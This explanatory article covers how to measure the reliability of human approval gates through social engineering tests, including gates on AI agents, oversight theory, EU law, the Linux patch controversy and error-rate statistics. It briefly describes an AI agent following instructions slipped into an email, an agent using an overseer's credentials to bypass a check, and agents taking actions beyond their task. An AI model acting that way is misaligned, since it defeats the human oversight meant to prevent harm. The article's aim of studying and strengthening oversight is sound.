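# How Reliable Is Human Approval of High-Stakes Actions? Evidence from Social Engineering Tests

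## What is an approval gate, and what does it mean to test one by social engineering?

An approval gate is a point in a process where an action waits for a person, the approver, to allow or refuse it. Organisations use approval gates for consequential actions, which are actions on software, accounts, data or money that are hard or impossible to undo. Examples include resetting a password, changing live code, making a payment and releasing personal records. More recently, organisations have also used approval gates for actions by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, email or a browser.

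IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes several degrees of human involvement with AI agents. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In a looser one, the agent stops for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the record afterwards. The guidance says people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, so in practice human oversight depends mostly on a few approval gates. How reliable those gates are depends on how often approvers refuse requests they should refuse, and one way to measure this is to send them such requests.

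### One request and five places to fail

Suppose an online retailer keeps the names, addresses and order histories of 400,000 customers in one database. An analyst in marketing asks the data manager to approve exporting a copy, today, to an outside firm that studies buying patterns. If the data manager clicks "approve", the export runs and can't be undone.

Approval can fail at five stages here. First, the request may come from someone other than the analyst, or from an AI agent following instructions that a stranger slipped into an email. Second, the ticket shown to the data manager may describe a "customer sample, 500 rows" when the query retrieves the whole table. Third, she may not check the request, though she could look for a contract with the outside firm or call the analyst on the number in the staff directory. Fourth, she may find no contract, feel uneasy, and approve anyway because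 the message mentions a director who is waiting. Fifth, even after a sound decision, someone may change the destination address between her approval and the export, so the data goes somewhere she did not approve.

A perfect check at one stage does not make up for a failure at another. A data manager can verify the analyst's identity beyond doubt and still approve the wrong query if the ticket misdescribes it.

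### Testing the gate

Social engineering means getting a person to do something by deception, pressure or persuasion, without breaking a technical barrier. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, lists its targets as "trust, authority, fear, and social compliance". NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives several definitions. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while others add gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. The wider sense matters for approvers because the data manager can do harm just by saying yes, without revealing anything.

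The pretext is the false story that makes a request seem legitimate. In the example, it consists of the analyst, the outside firm and the deadline.

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack used to find weaknesses in a system, including its staff. NIST's *penetration testing* gives a common definition, in which assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. These constraints distinguish testers from criminals, and IEEE's *Penetration Testing* notes that formal methods fix the scope, authorisation and reporting in advance. To test an approval gate, testers submit a planted request that a correct approver would refuse, and they make sure that approving it would do no harm.

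A wrongful approval can happen in four ways, and what it means depends on which one occurred. The data manager may believe the pretext, in which case someone has deceived her about the facts. She may doubt it but be persuaded to give way because the requester is insistent, senior or merely pleasant. She may be too tired or hurried to look properly. The decline in scrutiny as a person handles more requests is called approval fatigue, and it can happen without an attacker. Finally, she may look carefully at a screen that shows something other than what will run.

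Social engineering tests measure deception and persuasion, but fatigue and hurry also affect the result because a planted request arrives among real work. The log records the same click whether the approver believed the story or never read it. A single measured rate therefore combines these causes, and separating them requires further evidence, such as how long the approver looked at the request or what she remembers thinking. Mismatches between what the screen shows and what the software executes mostly don't affect the result. A false phone call or email cannot establish whether such a mismatch exists, so finding one requires a technical test of the software.

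The distinction matters because each route needs a different fix. A callback, which checks a request by contacting the supposed requester through a channel already on file, helps against deception. It does little for an approver who knows the rule but is afraid to apply it to a director. A misleading screen calls for two technical fixes. One is a trusted display, a description of the pending action produced by software that the requester cannot influence. The other is binding, a guarantee that the action executed is exactly the one approved.

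### Four outcomes and two error rates

Every request is either one the approver should grant or one she should refuse, and she either grants it or refuses it.

| | Approver grants | Approver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request she should refuse | Wrongful approval | Correct refusal |
| Request she should grant | Correct approval | False refusal |

The wrongful approval rate is the share of requests deserving refusal that approvers grant under stated conditions. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that they refuse. If approvers grant 6 of 40 planted requests they should refuse, and refuse 10 of 200 legitimate ones, the wrongful approval rate is 15% and the false refusal rate is 5%.

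Neither rate means much alone. An approver who refuses everything has a wrongful approval rate of zero and is useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, treats this kind of checking as signal detection, the statistical theory of telling a signal from noise, and warns that a test scoring only the errors people catch will reward suspicion. Let H be the share of bad requests the approver refuses and F the share of good requests she refuses. Two quantities then describe her:

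d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The value d′ measures how well the approver tells bad requests from good ones. The criterion, c, measures her bias towards approving or refusing, and is negative when she is biased towards refusing.

A hypothetical approver who refuses 90% of bad requests and 10% of good ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A colleague who refuses 99% of bad requests and 50% of good ones has a d′ of 2.33 and a c of −1.16. The colleague's lower d′ means he is slightly worse at telling bad requests from good ones, even though he wrongly approves only 1% of bad requests and the first approver wrongly approves 10%. His rate is lower because he refuses requests more often, including half of the firm's legitimate ones.

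That may still be the right policy for some gates. The same work gives the threshold that maximises expected value, which for an approver reads:

β* = [P(good) ÷ P(bad)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false refusal) ÷ (value of a correct refusal + cost of a wrongful approval)]

She should refuse when what she sees is more than β* times as probable from a bad request as from a good one. If one request in a hundred is bad, the first bracket is 99. If the stakes on a bad request are 33 times those on a good one, β* is 3, and she should refuse only when the evidence favours a bad request by more than three to one. If the stakes are 990 times as large, as they might be for an irreversible export of 400,000 customer records, β* is 0.1, and she should grant the export only when the evidence favours a good request by at least ten to one.

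The drawbacks of strict review are easy to underestimate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models, not people, as reviewers, and compared their reviews with and without a detailed record of the steps behind the work. Adding the record lowered the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that would mean 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

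### What an approver needs, and how an attacker can take it away

Most of the theory about when a human check works comes from research on human oversight of AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce risk by monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An approval gate is a narrow case of oversight, with the advantage that the action waits for approval. An approver who does nothing therefore blocks the action, whereas a running system carries on if its monitor is inattentive.

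Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to be an effective overseer. Causal power means being able to make a real difference, so a refusal has to stop the export. A stop button wired to nothing is what they call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is present and what would avert it. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, without a stronger conflicting interest. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

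These conditions fit the four routes fairly well. A pretext or a misleading screen removes the approver's epistemic access. If the software executes something else regardless of her decision, she also loses causal power. Exhaustion weakens both self-control and epistemic access. Persuasion is harder to place, because an approver who gives way to a director may have lost some self-control, or she may have let the wish to please displace the wish to protect the data. Sterz and colleagues also worry that accountability, although it can sharpen attention, can also deter people from overriding a system if every override means writing a report.

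They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an approver fooled by a good pretext was not fully responsible for the approval, because she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. This is a problem for any organisation that installs a gate mainly to make somebody answerable. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe badly designed oversight as an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

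Fatigue and dull work can weaken the four conditions unintentionally, but *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone undermines them on purpose. Five of the seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity agency, and the other two are academics who also worked on the four conditions. The team argues that an overseer needs far-reaching rights to stop or correct a system, and that anyone who gains control of the overseer can use those rights. Adding a human safeguard therefore also adds to the attack surface, the total set of points at which an attacker could get in or do damage.

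They conclude that organisations should threat-model oversight as they would any other IT application. That means mapping data flows, marking where privileges change, listing the assets to protect, working through possible attacks, and then choosing countermeasures. Their assets are the usual three from computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) plus the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. To identify attacks they use the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Flooding the overseers' network deprives them of causal power, poisoned training data erodes their understanding of the system, coercion takes away their self-control, and bribery undermines their fitting intentions. An AI agent with access to an overseer's credentials could also be the attacker, acting in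 the overseer's name to bypass the check.

Ditz and colleagues treat social engineering mainly as a way to steal a login. In their worked example, a clinic's doctors hand over their remote-access credentials after receiving a message that seems to come from IT support. The scheme handles the data manager's case less well, because she keeps her login and uses it herself. The impostor impersonates the requester, not the overseer, and she loses epistemic access, which the scheme does not list among the assets that spoofing puts at risk. The omission looks accidental, since the paper's advice on training mentions people who impersonate authority figures. The larger limit is that the analysis is conceptual. It identifies where an attacker could target an overseer, but it does not measure how often the attack would work, and it leaves the evaluation of countermeasures to future research.

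### What European law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the resulting division of responsibility between the providers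 of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them as asymmetric.

None of this requires approval gates in general. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though there may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends largely on its field of use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or medicine, rather than on how consequential its actions are. A retailer's AI agent therefore does not become high-risk merely by exporting data that nobody can get back.

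The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the preamble of that law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14.

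That wording contains no error rate, and it is unclear how anyone will show that oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two extremes, a checklist and an empirical test. With the checklist, an auditor could confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. The empirical test would put overseers in front of a system for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they catch. The checklist takes little effort, but a gate that stops nothing can pass it. The empirical test gives real evidence, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply in other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and testing where its answers are unclear.

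Singapore's voluntary guidance goes further, with IMDA recommending regular audits of human oversight, including how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Those figures are easy to collect, but an approver who grants 99% of requests may be careless or may receive very few bad ones. Nobody can tell which from the log without knowing which requests were bad, as testers do for the requests they plant.

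## How is a social engineering test of approvers designed and carried out?

Testers need to decide beforehand what a correct approver would do with each request, so that they know which requests are bad. Published guidance offers little help with this. In *Refining the POINTER “Human Firewall” Pentesting Framework*, Archibald and Renaud (2019) reviewed 40 publications on penetration tests of staff, few of which explained in much detail how to test people. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not cover testing people in its penetration testing guidance either. Testers therefore have to piece together a procedure from general security guidance, research on phishing (fraudulent email) and a few field tests.

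### Choosing the action and getting permission

Testers begin by choosing a single action and listing everyone who can approve it. For the retailer in the earlier example, the action might be any export of more than 10,000 customer records. The list would include the data manager, deputies, night staff and contractors, because an attacker can pick whoever is easiest to fool. A wrongful approval rate applies only to the people on that list, and only if the testers sample from it fairly. *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015) describes phone tests in which the caller posed as a new IT employee and tried to obtain passwords from unit managers and from staff in human resources, finance, sales and law. These were sensible groups to test, but the share of them who gave up a password does not estimate the share across the whole company.

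Managers must set the goals of a test and approve it in writing before it begins, according to the main US guide to security testing, which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for NIST. NIST also expects outside testers to keep a signed copy of the plan, and security guards to know how to verify that a tester is genuine. Kelm and Volkamer, in *Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework*, would also get the staff association's agreement, because testing employees' behavior can raise legal problems about monitoring them. If the pretext uses the name of a real director or supplier, the testers need that person's or firm's agreement as well.

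The approvers must not know about the test, but someone else in the organisation has to. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, restricts this knowledge to a small "control team". A test of approvers needs a similar group, with the power to stop the test at any moment. The framework also calls for a thorough legal analysis of the testers' plans, which may include email, telephone and in-person ruses.

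### Writing the requests

A planted request needs a flaw that the approver can find using the checks available to her. In the export example, the register of suppliers might contain no contract with the outside firm, or the row count in the query might not match the ticket. If no available check would expose the flaw, granting the request is a fault in the approval process rather than in the approver, and testers should count it separately.

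Requests should also vary in difficulty, because a low wrongful approval rate on clumsy requests proves very little. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, set out a method for grading simulated phishing emails. Testers first count the cues that might give the email away. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, generic greetings and time pressure, and each instance counts, so an email with five language errors has five cues from those alone. Testers then score how well the story fits the recipient's work, which Dawkins and Jacobs call premise alignment. They give each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points and combine them:

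Premise alignment = (resemblance to a work process + relevance to the job + fit with current events + worry about not complying) − previous training or warnings

A score of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. The two measures together give the difficulty of detection:

| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
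| 9–14 | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| 15 or more | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose a planted export request scores 8 for resembling the usual process, 8 for relevance, 4 for timing and 4 for worry. The data manager has had a little relevant training, which subtracts 2, so the request's alignment is 22. With five cues, it is very difficult to detect. A cruder request that scores 4, 4, 0 and 6 on the same measures, sent to someone whose training subtracts 4, has an alignment of 10. With sixteen cues, it is in the class that is easiest to detect.

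The scale needs some adapting for approvers. Many of its cues, such as logos and link addresses, have no equivalent in a phone call or an internal ticket. Pressure also affects the rating in opposite directions. A sense of urgency counts as a cue, so the email is rated as easier to detect, but worry about the consequences of inaction raises the alignment score, so it is rated as harder. That may be fair for detection, since urgency can both alarm and distract, but the rating does not distinguish an approver who misses the deception from one who suspects it and gives way to the director anyway. To measure this difference, testers should vary pressure independently of the other cues. They should also compare trained and untrained staff on identical wording rather than on requests with the same grade, because the formula already adjusts for training.

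Kelm and Volkamer also grade their attacks by difficulty, but they work through the levels in order and stop once 10 to 30% of the targets fall for an attack, a threshold they say still needs confirming. This saves money and locates a weak point. But testers have to send requests at every level to find out how the wrongful approval rate changes with difficulty.

Each planted request should have a legitimate counterpart that matches it in length, tone, urgency and value, and differs only in the fact that determines whether it should be approved. The data manager might get one request to export records to a firm with a valid contract and another to export them to a firm without one. Ordinary requests can't fully replace these counterparts. Most are probably routine, so approvers could wrongly refuse few of them and still refuse half of the legitimate requests that look unusual. Nobody knows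 for certain that every ordinary request was legitimate, either.

### Running the test

Testers should randomize which request each approver gets, when it arrives and through which channel. If the hardest requests all go to the night shift, testers can't separate the effect of the hour from the effect of the wording. They can group approvers by shift and channel, then assign requests at random within each group. When a request arrives within a shift also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue among users of AI agents, who face repeated prompts. A test run only in the first ten minutes of the day would miss that fatigue.

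Approvers also talk to each other. In the phone tests described above, the testers drew each new sample from a different room so that the people in it would not have heard about earlier calls. Kelm and Volkamer likewise recommend different targets for different attacks, since every attempt makes people more suspicious. They accept that a small firm may not have enough staff for this, but argue that the result is still realistic because a real attacker would face the same wary people. Warning colleagues is useful behaviour, so testers should record it and not just treat it as contamination.

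Approving a planted request must do no harm, but the approver must not be able to tell that it is harmless. Testers can add a check after the approval step that recognises the planted request by a hidden reference number, records the approval and discards the action. With an AI agent, they can replace the command in a genuine approval prompt with a dangerous one and discard it after the approver clicks. They can also use false data. NIST suggests that organisations consider using false records on a separate system when a test could expose sensitive personal data, but cautions that such systems usually differ from the live one and can hide weaknesses. Kelm and Volkamer go further and carry out only small parts of an attack, for instance by inviting staff to register for an invented social event and doing nothing more. This is safe, but registering for a social event is a poor substitute for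 approving an export.

Testers must define success before they start. *Sit Back, Relax, And Tell Me All Your Secrets* (Kirk, Foreman and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in which students tested the staff of a local insurance company by phone. One caller asked about a sponsorship cheque, then tried to have the money paid into another account. The employee checked and said that the cheque was already in the post and the money couldn't go to another account. The team counted the call as a certain level of penetration because the caller had gained her trust. In a test of approvers, the same call would count as a correct refusal.

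An approver may grant or refuse a request, ask a question, pass the request to a colleague or leave it unanswered. Not answering blocks the action at most gates, but it isn't evidence that anyone spotted the deception. An approver may also grant a request and report it two minutes later, which could be soon enough to stop a payment but not an export. The log should therefore include the decision, the time taken, the records opened, any callback and any report, each with a timestamp.

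The debrief can recover some of what the log misses. *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* has the tester interview the employees who gave information away, while IT staff ask them to change their passwords. It makes sense to ask approvers how they reached a decision before telling them which requests were false, since they may revise their account once they know. Testers should also interview some who refused, because they may have checked the request carefully or just been too busy to deal with it. Debriefing early can tip off colleagues the testers haven't reached yet, but waiting may leave someone worrying for weeks that she has leaked customer data.

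### Three designs and what each can estimate

The most familiar design, the one-off penetration test, does not follow this procedure. Testers look for any way in, choosing the targets and the story and changing both when an attempt fails. NIST describes the process as a loop in which each discovery informs the next attack. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it cannot give a wrongful approval rate, because testers choose attempts that are likely to succeed and stop when they have what they need.

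A little arithmetic shows how misleading a single success can be. If each approver independently grants a false request with probability p, the chance that at least one of n approvers grants it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approver independently has a 5% chance of granting the request, a test of 50 approvers has a 92% chance of at least one success. If each has a 30% chance, a test of only 8 approvers has a 94% chance. The testers would probably report "we got in" in both cases, although approvers in the second firm are six times as likely to grant the request. The result is even less informative when testers choose the people most likely to comply. The Dutch professional magazine Compact describes a test in which a consultant stood at a client's entrance and invited employees to take part in a survey about a Christmas activity. The testers had picked the people they approached to make success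 as likely as possible.

The official tests of financial firms are elaborate versions of this design. CBEST, the UK scheme, simulates attacks on the live systems of banks, insurers and market infrastructure. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* draws on 13 assessments, in which testers exploited staff who were susceptible to social engineering and help desks that did little or nothing to authenticate callers. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics but did not report the number of attempts or how many of the 13 firms had weak help desks. The EU's tests are also a limited source of success rates. The ECB does not grade them as pass or fail, and the template in its *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test summaries has a place for "leg-ups", or help given to the testers. Significant banks must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes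 TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), so the results can also go out of date.

Penetration tests can still be a good choice. If a help desk resets passwords without asking who is calling, its manager should fix that at once. Making 200 more calls to measure exactly how often it happens would waste time.

In a scripted audit, testers put a fixed set of requests to a sample of approvers. This gives a rate for that script, population and week, provided the script stays the same from call to call. Kirk and colleagues' students followed a flow chart that let them offer false credentials twice before ending the call, which kept them from pressing anyone too hard. But they also tailored each story to documents they had found in the company's rubbish and improvised the rest. Two callers who differed in their skill at improvising could get different rates from the same employees.

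A Dutch test falls between these two designs. *Stealing for science* (2012) describes how Trajce Dimkov of the University of Twente lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff members, supposedly for a user survey, and then asked students to steal them. The students succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts. Random selection makes this result more informative than a test of hand-picked victims. But the students chose their own methods, and it seems quite possible that they could return after a failure, since the number of thefts equals the number of laptops. If so, the 50% success rate partly reflects their persistence.

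Continuous planting means slipping a few false requests into live work all year round. Employers already do this with simulated phishing emails, though Dawkins and Jacobs warn that click rates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. Continuous planting is the only one of the three designs that can follow the same approvers through a whole shift or show whether a new screen changed anything. It needs the most preparation, because the safeguard that stops approved false requests from being carried out has to work every time. Approvers may also learn to recognise the testers' style, which would improve their measured performance without making them more resistant to real attackers.

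| Design | What the testers fix in advance | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off penetration test | Goal and limits | Whether a way in exists, and what it leads to | No meaningful denominator |
| Scripted audit | Requests, sample and scoring | Error rates for one script at one time | Dates quickly and covers few pretexts |
| Continuous planting | Requests, random schedule and scoring | Error rates by difficulty, shift and channel, and changes over time | Costly, and approvers may learn the style |

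The error rates from the last two designs still have a margin of error, which can be wide when the sample is small. For technical security, NIST recommends running cheaper tests at regular intervals and a full penetration test perhaps once a year. The same arrangement would suit approval gates, because a penetration test can reveal a pretext that nobody had thought of, which testers can then add to the planted requests.

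### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Marusenko, Sokolov and Skladannyi state in *Social Engineering Penetration Testing in Higher Education Institutions* that these tests work only when people do not expect them, and that this also makes them ethically difficult. An approver who has consented to a particular planted request will recognize it and refuse it.

The employer can avoid part of this problem by telling approvers that false requests will arrive from time to time, without saying when or what they will look like. This notice may make people more careful and so lower the wrongful approval rate, which would distort a one-off audit. The effect matters less when the employer plants false requests continuously, because the notice and the tests are then permanent conditions of the job, and the measured rate reflects the approval process as the organisation normally runs it.

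Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, tried to limit the harm by changing who is deceived. They were concerned that badly run tests could upset employees, invade their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation, and lead to lawsuits and lost productivity. In their environment-focused method, the custodian, who looks after the target object, knows about the test and helps with it, so the testers learn about the surroundings and the other staff. In the custodian-focused method, the custodian isn't told, which is more realistic but puts more strain on them. If the data manager, who is in the custodian's position, knows about the test, it can still show whether reception or the help desk would let an impostor through to her, but it can't measure her own decisions.

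Blaming approvers who fail a test can distort the results as well as hurt the people blamed. The essay *Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests* describes employees who clicked on test emails and then received formal reprimands or lost privileges, and one whom a superior berated in front of the whole company. Approvers who expect that treatment have good reason to refuse anything unusual, which lowers the wrongful approval rate but also blocks legitimate requests. They also have a reason to keep quiet after a mistake, when a prompt report might still limit the damage. NIST wants testers to use the results to improve security, not to single out individuals. The simplest safeguard is for testers to give managers only group figures and keep the names to themselves.

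Even so, some damage to trust may remain. Kirk and colleagues think that a test permanently changes the relationship between employees and managers, and that staff may come to see management as an adversary. Their project also affected people outside the company. The students took papers from the rubbish, including vehicle accident reports and credit card statements, and so read private records about people who probably did not know about the test.

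### The flawed Linux patches

The best-known dispute over such a test involved volunteers and engineers who had never agreed to be tested. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, used invented identities to email a handful of small patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs, but the researchers had designed them to introduce security flaws. Kernel maintainers are approvers because a patch goes no further until one of them accepts it.

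Wu and Lu said they were studying the review process, not the people in it. They also said that whenever a maintainer responded favourably to a patch, they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version, so no bad code from the experiment entered the kernel. They had not consulted the university's ethics board before they began, but it later decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The researchers later explained that they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

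The maintainers did not accept this. In April 2021 another member of Lu's group submitted patches that reviewers considered worthless, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, suspected another experiment. The student said the patches came from a new analysis tool. Kroah-Hartman told fellow maintainers to reject future contributions from the university and began removing about 190 earlier ones. The researchers apologised for wasting the community's effort and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Developers then rechecked more than 400 contributions from the university. In May the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that the great majority were sound, and that maintainers had caught or ignored all the deliberately bad patches except those that turned out to be valid.

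The researchers were right that warning every reviewer in advance would have ruined the experiment. But they could have told a few senior maintainers, much as a bank tells its control team, and given them the power to stop it. Those maintainers could have blocked the patches themselves, whereas the actual safeguard relied on the researchers noticing each favourable reply before anyone merged the code. It is less clear who could have given permission for everyone else. A bank can authorise tests of its own employees, but senior maintainers don't employ the kernel reviewers, many of whom work for other companies or for nobody.

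## What does a measured rate say about the real risk?

Suppose the retailer's approvers grant 6 of 40 export requests planted in a scripted audit, a wrongful approval rate of 15%. A real attacker would probably tell a different story to a different person, perhaps on a busier day, and might try again after a refusal. Estimating the attacker's chance of success therefore requires adjusting the 15%, and most of the adjustments raise it.

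### The conditions behind a rate

A test estimates a conditional probability:

w(r, a, e, s) = P(approval | bad request r, approver of kind a, attacker's effort e, working conditions s)

Here r covers the action and the story, a covers the approver's job and experience, e covers the attacker's research, skill and persistence, and s includes the hour, the length of the queue and how often bad requests turn up. Nobody can measure w for every combination of these. Testers measure its average over the combinations they happened to use, so a different mix can produce a different rate even if no approver behaves differently.

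Phishing tests suggest how large this effect can be, although clicking a link is a smaller step than approving an export. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The firm's security staff graded 19 email templates on the NIST difficulty scale, and the researchers assigned the templates to employees at random. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. With these employees, a test with four-fifths easy emails and one-fifth hard ones would give a click rate of 8.6%, and the reverse mix would give 13.4%. A firm that sent mostly hard emails one year and mostly easy ones the next would appear to have made its staff safer, even if their behaviour had not changed.

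Difficulty grades miss some of what matters about a request. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covers several companies, found that an email's story predicted dangerous interactions but its grade did not. Limited offers led to considerably more of these interactions than some other stories. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) describes an experiment in which 115 university students and staff each handled four phishing emails. The one asking for credit card details fooled 30% of them, and the one that seemed to come from a known sender fooled 88%.

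Workload had no clear effect in the same experiment. Participants with a heavy workload fell for an average of 2.60 of the four emails, and those with a light workload fell for 2.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers therefore can't assume that a busier day means a higher rate, although workload may still matter in some cases.

### Sampling error

Even if the conditions match, chance affects the result. Suppose approvers refuse all of 30 planted requests. If their true wrongful approval rate is p, and each decision is independent, the probability of 30 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This probability falls to 5% when

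p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

So even after a perfect score, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, approvers would have to refuse 299 planted requests without a mistake.

When approvers grant some of the requests, testers need both a lower and an upper bound on the true rate. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It fails badly when approvers grant no requests, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which deals with the same problem in small tests of language models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

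The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every true rate that would not make the observed count too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would. For x approvals in n requests, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives the two ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves for proportions. For a 95% interval they are:

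lower = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The lower end is 0 when x = 0, and the upper end is 1 when x = n.

The Wilson interval follows the same idea but uses the normal curve as an approximation. It contains every true rate that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error worked out from the supposed true rate rather than the observed one. If p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends are:

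[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), statisticians generally consider the exact interval too wide unless n is large and the textbook one too narrow when n or p is small, with Wilson's as a compromise. In practice the choice matters much less than the number of requests:

| Approvals | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
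|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–12% | 0–11% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 6–30% | 7–29% |
| 910 of 1,053 | 86% | 84–88% | 84–88% |

For 0 of 30, the upper ends are above 9.5% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where each of 1,053 paid testers encountered one dangerous command and 910 approved it. The retailer's sample is much smaller, so its board can't tell from 6 approvals in 40 whether its approvers let through one bad request in fourteen or more than one in four.

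These intervals account only for sampling error. If the testers used an unconvincing story, more requests would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Many decisions by few people

The calculations above also assume that every decision is independent, which is rarely true if each approver gets several requests. Careless approvers tend to grant many requests and suspicious approvers tend to grant few, so another decision by the same person adds less information than a decision by someone new.

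The size of the loss is easy to derive. Score each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, so that a single decision has variance p(1 − p). Suppose each person makes m decisions and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of that person's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent decisions, it would be m p(1 − p). The extra factor is the design effect:

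DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect (DE) gives the effective sample size, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, a simulated AI agent needed approval for every action. Each of 34 people decided on 7 actions that went beyond the agent's task, and together they approved 96 of the 238. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8, and the 238 decisions carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the 40% approval rate is then 31% to 51%, compared with 34% to 47% if the repetition is ignored. If each person gave the same answer all 7 times, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 34.

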